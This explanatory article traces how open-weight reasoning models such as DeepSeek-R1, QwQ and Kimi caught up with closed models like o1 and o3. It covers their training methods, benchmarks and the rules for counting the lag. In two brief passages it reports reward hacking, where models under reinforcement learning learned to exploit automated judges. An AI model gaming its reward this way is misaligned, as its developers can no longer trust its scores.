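# How quickly open-weight models matched closed reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

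## Reasoning models, open weights and what the lag measures

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a reward signal makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI released the first model of this kind, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It was closed, meaning that customers could use it through ChatGPT or a programming interface but nobody outside the company could download it.

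Other developers have since published reasoning models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. The best-known developers are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Their open-weight models have repeatedly matched scores that closed models had reached some months earlier. Researchers' 2026 estimates of this lag differ by a factor of three.

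### What a reasoning model does differently

Developers trained most earlier chat models in two stages. The models first learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then tuned them on example answers written by people and on people's ratings of their replies. Given a mathematics problem, these models began answering almost at once. Users could improve the result by adding a phrase like "let's think step by step", but the training did little to reward long derivations that reached the correct answer.

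OpenAI disclosed only the outline of what it had changed. The detail came in January 2025, when Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described how DeepSeek trained its own reasoning models. The simplest case is R1-Zero, an experimental version that skipped the human-written examples altogether. For each question the model writes 16 complete attempts. A program then checks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Nothing grades the reasoning itself. Each attempt's reward $r_i$ then becomes an advantage, a measure of how it did relative to the other fifteen:

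$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, within limits that keep each step small. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a large supply of questions that are hard but that the model can sometimes solve, with answers a machine can check.

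DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps on 32 questions each, about 5.3 million attempts in total. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, though DeepSeek did not reward length, and began to include checks of earlier steps and second approaches. Late in the run, the engineers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. This is decent evidence that the extra text accounted for some of the gain in accuracy.

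Accuracy also rises with the number of tokens a finished model uses on a question. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, the company's chat model at the time, solved 12% of the AIME 2024 problems on average. The full o1 model solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. The full o1 was not available to the public that day. OpenAI instead released o1-preview, an early version that scored 44.6% with one attempt and 56.7% with 64.

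A reasoning model's score depends on how much reasoning it does before answering. Developers now offer this as a setting, usually called reasoning effort. The model database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has separate entries for GPT-5.2 with no thinking and with low, medium, high and extra-high effort. Comparing one model's best setting with another's default can add months to the measured lag or remove them.

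The gains are uneven across subjects too. DeepSeek's researchers avoided using a neural network as judge in the reasoning part of training, because models under heavy reinforcement learning tend to find answers that score well without being good. This limited the method mostly to mathematics, code and logic. Even within code, DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the checks took so long to run, and Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 was not hugely better at these tasks than the company's ordinary chat model. At OpenAI, human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks.

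### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The hidden part may include several language models, along with software that alters the input or the output. A closed model's score may thus reflect a whole product, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it is due to any single language model.

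The same paper defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it. Anyone with the hardware can then compute the exact probability the model assigns to every possible next token. Running the model properly takes work, and a badly configured copy can score below the developer's reported results.

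People often call open-weight models open source, which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. Version 1.0 requires developers to publish the parameters and the complete code for training and running the system, and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Few prominent models meet this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4 as open-weight, and notes that the Llama models come with restrictive licences and without training code. Fully open models include the OLMo and SmolLM families, which *Instella* (2025) cites as examples alongside its own models. Licences also vary among open-weight models. Epoch AI's database lists DeepSeek-V3.2 as unrestricted and Kimi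 K2 Thinking as open for restricted use. Studies of the lag mostly ignore these licence differences and record only whether and when the public could download the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without the missing data and code. Downloading R1 gives someone its abilities but not the means to produce the next R1, which limits what "catching up" can mean. Rival developers face the same limit. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought and showed users a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore establish whether DeepSeek used the same recipe, only that its recipe led to similar scores on some tests.

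Similar numbers can also come from quite different work. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, a shortcut called distillation, and reported that they reasoned far better than the originals. These models benefited from R1's expensive reinforcement learning. A milder form of borrowing can happen by accident. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They said they had not included such answers on purpose.

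The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model reaching it, by whatever route. A short lag is compatible with independent invention, copying, or a mixture of the two that outsiders cannot separate.

### The tests

A handful of tests, or benchmarks, supply most of the scores:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest of 15 problems for strong high-school students, with a number as the answer to each. One problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so small differences on a single year's exam mean little.
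- MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, an older collection of competition mathematics that OpenAI already considered too easy in 2024 to separate the leading models.
- GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at the level of doctoral study.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems by date, so that testers can restrict themselves to recent ones.
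- SWE-bench hands the model a real problem report from an open-source software project and asks for a code change that passes the project's tests. Most published scores use SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers checked.
- Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of about 2,500 very hard questions by specialists in many academic fields.
- FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, some at research level, most of which it keeps unpublished.
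- ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two editions the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

The usual tests all have answers that someone can mark right or wrong, and so do the tasks on which developers train reasoning models. The tests therefore cover the kind of work where reinforcement learning is most effective, and they provide little evidence of how far open-weight models trail in, for instance, drafting a contract or advising a patient.

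### Score gap and lag

On any given date the difference between the best closed and the best open-weight model can take two forms. The score gap is the difference in points. The lag is a difference in time, and the version that most studies report is backward-looking: how long ago the closed frontier, meaning the best score of any publicly released closed model, stood where the best open-weight model stands now. (How long open-weight models will need to reach today's frontier is a separate question, with an answer that arrives only later.)

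The lag in months can shrink even when the gap in points stays the same. In an invented example, the best closed model scores 40 points in month 0 on an index with no maximum score. The top closed score rises by 1 point a month during the first year and 2 points a month during the second, and the best open-weight model is always exactly 8 points behind.

| Month | Closed frontier | Best open-weight model | Score gap | Month when the closed frontier stood at the open-weight score | Lag |
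|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 42 | 8 points | 2 | 8 months |
| 14 | 56 | 48 | 8 points | 8 | 6 months |
| 16 | 60 | 52 | 8 points | 12 | 4 months |
| 24 | 76 | 68 | 8 points | 20 | 4 months |

The score gap stays at 8 points, but the lag halves to four months because the closed developers have sped up. Where the closed curve is straight, the lag equals the score gap divided by the closed developers' rate of improvement. The gap can also grow while the lag stays the same. If open-weight developers followed the same closed curve exactly six months late, the gap would double from 6 points in month 12 to 12 points in month 24. A commentator could then accurately report either that open-weight models were falling further behind in score or that they were keeping pace in time.

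In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag since January 2023 had averaged three months and the score gap around 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. For January to May 2026 it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. Both rose, but the change is slight given how rounded the figures are.

Points on different scales also can't be compared directly. Eight points on Epoch's index have no fixed relation to eight points on AIME, or to eight on the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) uses. Months are the same unit on every benchmark, which is much of their appeal.

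Frontiers advance one release at a time, so a lag measured in days grows until a better open-weight model comes out. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when its score was level with that of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed Anthropic model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days. Neither model had changed, but 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

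Even with the terms fixed, published estimates of the lag for 2026 disagree. Raschka gave 93 days on 3 December, and Epoch AI gave four months on 29 May. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave about eight months on 1 May. In late May, the AI researcher Håvard Ihle (2026) gave eight to ten months for tests with unpublished questions. The last three estimates appeared within about four weeks, too short a time for open-weight models to gain or lose four months, so the disagreement must come from what each source measured.

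## Developers' own scores: from o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

The earliest evidence of the catch-up comes from the developers' own announcements, which give release dates and scores. They show when a developer first reported that an open-weight model had matched a score OpenAI had already published. Eight releases between September 2024 and May 2025 are relevant here. Later open-weight models far outperform all eight. DeepSeek claimed "GPT-5 level performance" for its V3.2 in late 2025, according to United Nations University's *Inside DeepSeek's End-of-Year AI Breakthrough*, and in November 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on one composite index.

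### Two versions of o1 and the first replies

In September 2024 OpenAI published scores for the full o1 but released only o1-preview. It released the full model in December, with a system card (a safety document) dated 5 December (OpenAI, 2024). Other developers could therefore aim to match either o1-preview or the full o1, which scored thirty points higher on AIME 2024.

On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site and advertised "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and MATH (DeepSeek, 2024). Users could read the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI did not allow, but they could not download the model. DeepSeek promised open weights without giving a date (The Decoder, *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China*). At launch it had not shared a model card or detailed benchmarks either (Maginative, *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new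 reasoning model*). R1-Lite-Preview is evidence that a second company could build a reasoning model, but it was a closed model at launch, so it doesn't count towards the open-weight lag.

DeepSeek's claim also depended on how long the model reasoned. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relayed DeepSeek's AIME scores for R1-Lite-Preview, which were 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 66.7% with more than 100,000. Since o1-preview scored 44.6%, R1-Lite-Preview was well behind or well ahead depending on the length one picks. On Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates entrants much as chess players are rated, DeepSeek gave its model a rating of 1,450, against 1,428 for o1-preview. OpenAI's own figure for o1-preview was 1,258, which is 170 points below DeepSeek's figure, a gap nearly eight times the lead that DeepSeek claimed.

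A week later Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview, this time with downloadable weights. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, a post on his software weblog dated 27 November, described a 20-gigabyte download under the permissive Apache 2 licence. Qwen reported 50.0% on AIME and 90.6% on MATH-500, both above o1-preview's single-attempt scores, and 65.2% on GPQA, below o1-preview's score. On the developers' own figures, an open-weight model passed o1-preview in competition mathematics 76 days after o1-preview's release. The Decoder listed QwQ's limitations as switching between languages, getting caught in loops, and struggling with tasks that call for common sense.

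DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after the date on the o1 system card. R1-Zero and six smaller models came out with it.

### The reported scores

The percentages below are for one attempt per problem, averaged where the developer repeated the runs. Figures in brackets come from a majority vote among 64 attempts. A dash means the developer's published comparison left out the test.

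| Model | Who measured it, and how | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 Sept 2024 | OpenAI | 44.6 (56.7) | 85.5 | 73.3 (78.3) | – | 1,258 |
| o1, September version, unreleased | OpenAI, maximum thinking | 74.4 (83.3) | 94.8 | 77.3 (78.0) | – | 1,673 |
| R1-Lite-Preview, 20 Nov 2024 (closed) | DeepSeek, relayed by others | 21 to 66.7, by length of reasoning | 91.6 | behind o1-preview | behind o1-preview | 1,450 |
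| QwQ-32B-Preview, 27 Nov 2024 | Qwen | 50.0 | 90.6 | 65.2 (labelled GPQA) | 50.0 | – |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, same model | DeepSeek | 50.0 (60.0) | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 | – |
| o1-1217, Dec 2024 | official figures, copied by DeepSeek | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 63.4 | 2,061 |
| R1-Zero, 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 1,444 |
| R1, 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | 79.8 (86.7) | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |
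| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | 72.6 (83.3) | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |

OpenAI and SingleAPI, the second-hand source for R1-Lite-Preview's 91.6%, both label the mathematics test simply MATH.

This section covers three versions of o1. People who said in January 2025 that R1 had matched o1 were usually comparing it with the third, o1-1217, dated 17 December 2024. That version scored about five points higher on AIME than the one OpenAI described in September, but slightly lower on GPQA Diamond.

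The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports scores for both R1 and o1-1217 on ten tests, and each model leads on five. R1 leads by at most 2.5 points on AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified and the reading test DROP. Its AIME lead of 0.6 points is equivalent to less than a tenth of one problem. Three of o1's leads are much larger: 4.2 points on GPQA Diamond, 8.4 on the code-editing test Aider, and 16.9 on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. On these scores, it was fair to say that R1 had matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, but not overall.

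On GPQA Diamond, however, R1 scored 71.5%, below the 73.3% of o1-preview, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. R1-Zero, which anyone could also download, scored 75.8%. But it sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it met the requirements in only 47% of the prompts on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, so few people would have chosen it for everyday use.

DeepSeek took o1-1217's scores from official reports instead of running both models itself, because its researchers said the model's API was difficult to access from mainland China. OpenAI had tested the September o1 at its maximum thinking setting unless it stated otherwise, while DeepSeek capped R1 at 32,768 tokens per answer. Majority voting can also make comparisons misleading. R1's score with one attempt (79.8%) is below the September o1's score with 64 votes (83.3%), but R1 is ahead when both scores use majority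 voting.

The two rows for QwQ-32B-Preview show how much developers' scores for the same model can differ. Qwen's and DeepSeek's scores match to the decimal on mathematics but differ by 10.7 points on GPQA and 8.1 on LiveCodeBench. Different questions probably explain much of this. Qwen labelled its test GPQA, while DeepSeek used GPQA Diamond, a subset of that collection. DeepSeek also used LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and Qwen published before that period ended. Still, both differences are larger than any lead DeepSeek reported for R1 over o1-1217.

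Developers' scores also don't show whether the test questions were in the model's training data. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or solution, including about six million in mathematics alone. Its researchers acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 might therefore be contaminated.

Performance across a broad range of tasks is even harder to judge. In an informal trial, one user, writing in *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, found R1-Lite-Preview exactly level with o1-preview on high-school contest problems but noticeably worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. DeepSeek had better evidence for R1 from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and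 an experimental Google model in the site's ranking that adjusts for answer style.

The scores support the claim that by 20 January 2025 the public could download a model that solved about 80% of AIME 2024. Outsiders could check this, so DeepSeek had good reason not to inflate its numbers. OpenAI's scores are now much harder to check because it has retired o1-preview from its API and deprecated o1.

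### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, using an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Given the 16 attempts $o_1,\dots,o_{16}$ at a question $q$ and their advantages $A_i$, the update increases this quantity:

$$\mathcal{J}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

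The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the updated model with the one that wrote the attempt. It starts at 1, and a value of 2 means that the updated model is twice as likely to write the same thing. In the earlier example, a right attempt had an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Making the right attempt 1.5 times as likely raises its term from 1.7 to about 2.6, and making the wrong attempt half as likely raises its term from −0.6 to −0.3. Both changes increase $\mathcal{J}$.

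The clip function removes the incentive to raise a good attempt's probability beyond a cap. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a loose cap that applied only when an attempt had become eleven times as likely. The researchers found that lower values discarded the learning signal from many tokens and higher ones could make training unstable. The last term, $D_i$, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself. Its weight $\beta$ was only 0.001, and in the R1-Zero run DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

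An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That prediction is especially hard for reasoning models, which often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier. GRPO has no second network and instead compares the model's attempts with one another. In DeepSeek's test on the MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit was therefore that training needed less computation and less tuning.

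R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and alternated supervised training with reinforcement learning:

1. The base model trained on a few thousand examples of legible reasoning. R1-Zero had written the originals, and a filter had kept those that were readable and correct. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more on that pattern, and people checked the results. The model that came out of this stage solved only 59.0% of AIME 2024, against R1-Zero's 77.9%, though it followed instructions much better.
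2. A round of reinforcement learning added a reward for staying in one language, equal to the share of words in the right language. AIME accuracy recovered to 74.0%.
3. The model from the second stage wrote many solutions to each of a large set of questions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. These supplied about 600,000 training examples, to which it added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks. AIME accuracy reached 78.1%, and the Aider code-editing score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%.
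4. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning covered general conversation as well as reasoning. Here DeepSeek did use neural networks as judges, to score helpfulness and safety, but only for the last 400 steps, because with longer exposure the model learned to exploit the judges. AIME accuracy ended at 79.8%.

R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, so reinforcement learning alone had already produced nearly all of the mathematical ability. The other training stages helped more with programming. LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from 50.0% for R1-Zero to 65.9% for R1, and the Codeforces rating rose from 1,444 to 2,029.

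The number of questions was modest, with about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The mathematics set excluded proofs because a program cannot easily check them.

DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to train the six smaller models, which started from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models and had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek did not train them further with reinforcement learning. The smallest solved 28.9% of AIME 2024, more than GPT-4o (9.3%) or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%), and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6%.

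To test this shortcut, the researchers instead gave the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 47.0%, close to QwQ-32B-Preview's 50.0% and about 26 points below the distilled version. For a model of that size, learning from R1's answers worked much better than repeating R1's training. R1's reasoning was visible and anyone could run the model, so from January 2025 every developer had a source of such answers.

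### What outsiders could repeat

Outsiders could run R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models on the day of release, and could read how the rewards worked and which stages the training went through. The researchers also described failed attempts, including a method that graded individual reasoning steps and a search procedure modelled on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. None of this was available for o1.

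Other researchers could not simply rerun DeepSeek-R1's training. The first version of the paper left out settings such as the learning rate and batch size, which DeepSeek published only in a later revision. DeepSeek released code for running the model but not for training it. It supplied the training examples as an attachment during peer review at *Nature*, which published the research in September 2025. In the revised preprint, DeepSeek also promises to make the examples public, but the text has "xxx" in place of the download address.

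Scale was another obstacle. The R1-Zero run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours and started from a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek's first experiments, on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, consistently failed to produce meaningful gains on AIME. The small models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with base models of 32 billion parameters or more. A university group could therefore test the method correctly on a small model and still see little improvement.

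DeepSeek's researchers later tested the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They chose it because it came out in August 2024, before o1, and so could not have learned from any reasoning model's output. After about 10,000 training steps, it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, and 18.1% of AIME 2025 problems, against 4.6%. Those scores are low, but they show that the method can work without any text from o1.

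The training dates of R1's own base model support the same conclusion. DeepSeek gives its knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1-preview's release. If that is accurate, the OpenAI answers that DeepSeek found in the model's web training data came from earlier chat models and contained none of o1's reasoning. The cutoff applies only to the base model, so it cannot rule out borrowing in the later stages of training.

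### The spring of 2025

By March open-weight developers were comparing their models with R1. Alibaba released QwQ-32B on 5 March, and Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, quoted the company's claim that the model's 32 billion parameters performed comparably to R1's 671 billion. The comparison slightly overstates QwQ-32B's efficiency, because R1 activates only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the two models do a similar amount of calculation. QwQ-32B's advantage was that its weights take up about a twentieth as much memory, and Alibaba pointed out that it could run on consumer hardware.

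Alibaba's recipe broadly resembled R1's. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ-32B is an efficient reasoning model*, a first phase of reinforcement learning covered mathematics and programming, using an answer checker and a server that ran the code, and a second phase covered general abilities. Alibaba published the weights but not the training data, which NVIDIA's model card, *qwen / qwq-32b*, lists as unknown. The comparison with R1 in *Compact Reasoning* uses AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and three tests of general ability, instruction-following and tool use. It drops MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the science test on which R1 had trailed, so the claim of parity covers neither.

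Alibaba followed with the Qwen3 family in April, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) documented it in May. By then DeepSeek and others had begun to report scores on AIME 2025, a newer exam that R1 could not have seen in training. R1 averaged 11.3 of the 15 problems (75%) and o1-1217 averaged 12.0 (80%), whereas R1 had been slightly ahead on the 2024 exam. Both gaps were smaller than one problem, so neither exam is enough to tell which model was better at mathematics. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized member of the new family, scored 72.9% on the 2025 exam in DeepSeek's comparison.

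DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May. By then OpenAI had released o3, the successor to o1, and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro. *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models* reports that the new version, R1-0528, scored below o3 but above Gemini 2.5 Pro on both AIME exams and on LiveCodeBench. It scored below both on GPQA Diamond, Aider and Humanity's Last Exam. Its strengths and weaknesses were much the same as R1's in January, but the closed models it was compared with were stronger.

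DeepSeek also released a small companion model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It scored 76.3% on AIME 2025, ahead of the larger Qwen3-32B and about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium setting (76.7%). The original R1 had scored about 75% on that exam with more than eighty times as many parameters. The small model had the lowest GPQA score in DeepSeek's comparison.

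## How counting rules change the lag

The release dates of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's 2024 and 2025 reasoning models are undisputed, but they support a lag of 46 days, 130 days or eight and a half months, depending on the counting rule.

The 46-day lag runs from the system card for the full o1 to R1, and the 130-day lag from o1-preview to R1. Both figures are based on treating R1's scores in mathematics and contest programming as a match. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses a stricter standard that combines several tests of the period, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, into one score. By that measure, R1 started 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with R1-0528, its May 2025 update, 258 days after o1-preview.

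### Which dates count

The lag behind a closed model can be counted from at least three dates: the end of training, the announcement, and the day customers can use it. OpenAI published the full o1's scores on 12 September 2024, so counting from the announcement gives a lag of 130 days for the full o1 as well, instead of 46.

The choice between announcement and release dates matters more for o3. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's model table. By announcement date, o3 became the closed frontier a month before R1 appeared, but among models people could use, o1 led Epoch AI's index until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it in late March 2025, about two months after R1. The release date is better for most purposes because outsiders can't check the scores of a model they can't use.

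Open-weight models sometimes launch before their weights are published, so the lag depends on which date is counted. Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*, a guide from the hosting company Pipeshift, dates the launch of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026 and the release of its weights to 27 July. Those 11 days add little to a lag of five months, but they add a quarter on the index where K3 trailed by about a month and a half. The gap was longer for DeepSeek. Its R1-Lite-Preview went online 69 days after o1-preview, but DeepSeek published no weights for a reasoning model until it released R1 another 61 days later.

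Training ends well before any of these dates. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They cite this delay to answer the objection that open-weight developers may seem to catch up faster in 2026 only because closed developers now hold models back for safety testing. For a recent comparison, they use Anthropic's Mythos. If it finished training in mid-February 2026, the public release of its relative, Claude Fable 5, came 114 days later, about half of GPT-4's delay. Counting from the end of training would then lengthen the early lags more than the recent ones and make the catch-up look faster still. Their reply is fair, but it rests on two models and an assumed date.

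scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives firmer dates for Mythos. Anthropic's employees had a version from 24 February, and the company launched Mythos Preview on 7 April as part of its Project Glasswing, nine weeks before Fable 5. The blogger uses the April date, since nobody knows when other developers' models were first available internally. The same gap in the record affects open-weight models, which also finish training before their developers publish them. The lag from completion to completion therefore grows only by the extra time closed developers wait. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month.

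Epoch AI scores only models with enough public benchmark results, and it warns that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. If they hold back a stronger model, Epoch's estimates would understate the lag in capability, though they would still describe the lag between models people can use.

### Which closed model is the match

Open-weight models seldom score exactly what some closed model scored, so researchers need a rule for the cases in between. R1-0528 is a convenient example because, in Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, it falls between two OpenAI models:

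| Model | Release | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, high effort | 12 September 2024 | 136.75 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 139.63 |
| o1, high effort | 17 December 2024 | 140.56 |

Measured from o1, the next closed model above it, R1-0528 was 162 days behind. Measured from o1-mini, the next one below, it was 258 days behind. A compromise is to draw a straight line between the two closed models and find the date at which the line passes the open-weight score:

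$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{open}} - \left[t_1 + \frac{s_{\text{open}} - s_1}{s_2 - s_1}\,(t_2 - t_1)\right]$$

Here $t_1$ and $s_1$ are the date and score of the lower-scoring closed model, and $t_2$ and $s_2$ are those of the higher-scoring one. R1-0528's score is 76% of the way from o1-mini's to o1's, and those two models were released 96 days apart, so the line reaches R1-0528's score about 73 days after o1-mini's release. This gives a lag of 185 days. Measuring from the next closed model above always gives the shortest of these estimates, and measuring from the next one below gives the longest. Interpolation gives a number in between, but it assumes a steady improvement that customers didn't experience, since no model was released on the interpolated date.

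A researcher can also fit smooth trend lines through all the closed and all the rival models and measure the horizontal distance between them. scaling01 did this for Kimi K3 alongside the other rules, on two composite indexes. The lags are in months from K3's launch on 16 July 2026:

| Rule | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Next model above | 1.22 | 4.37 |
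| Interpolated | 1.48 | 5.27 |
| Next model below | 1.61 | 5.29 |
| Fitted trend lines | 2.89 | 6.08 |

The blogger computed K3's preliminary Epoch score from the results published by then. The comparison is between Chinese and American models, but K3 was also the leading open-weight model, so the first three rows apply equally to the lag between open-weight and closed models.

The trend lines give the longest lag on both indexes, probably because K3 was unusually strong for its date and a line through all the Chinese releases gives that less weight. scaling01 prefers the trend lines because a single release moves them less, but concedes that they depend on the type of curve and can hide a real break in the trend. The choice of index changes the lag by about three months or more under every rule, compared with about 1.7 months for the choice of rule on either index.

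The lag also depends on how near-ties are counted. Epoch AI refits its index many times on random redraws of the benchmark results, and it treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the redraws. This standard is generous because it counts a match wherever the evidence is too weak to rule one out. Epoch AI's estimate for January to May 2026 is four months under this rule, but would be six months if a strictly higher score were required. A rough check supports the stricter version. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so its 8-point score gap equals nearly seven months of progress.

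The treatment of ties and the choice of starting date can combine to change the lag more than either does alone. On Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, o3 has 147.3. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 145.8, and the two models' 90% confidence intervals mostly overlap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the first major open-weight release to score higher than o3, with 148.2.

| Time to match o3 | From the announcement, 20 December 2024 | From the release, 16 April 2025 |
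|---|---|---|
| A near-tie is enough (Qwen3-235B, 25 July 2025) | 217 days | 100 days |
| Needs a higher score (Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026) | 403 days | 286 days |

The lag ranges from about three to thirteen months for one closed model on one index. The left-hand column also assumes that the December version of o3 was as capable as the one OpenAI released in April, which is the version with a score.

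### Backward- and forward-looking lag

R1 matched o1-preview in mathematics after 130 days. That lag can be counted as the forward-looking lag for September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or the backward-looking lag for January 2025, when R1 did. A chart of the trend looks quite different depending on which date it uses.

A chart that plots gaps by the closed model's release date understates recent gaps if it averages only completed ones, because quick matches enter the data while slower ones are still pending. In a hypothetical case, closed developers set a new record every month, and open-weight developers match half of the records after three months and half after nine. The true average gap is six months. After eight months, though, every match so far has taken three months, so the average is three. A reader could wrongly conclude that open-weight developers had recently doubled their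 speed.

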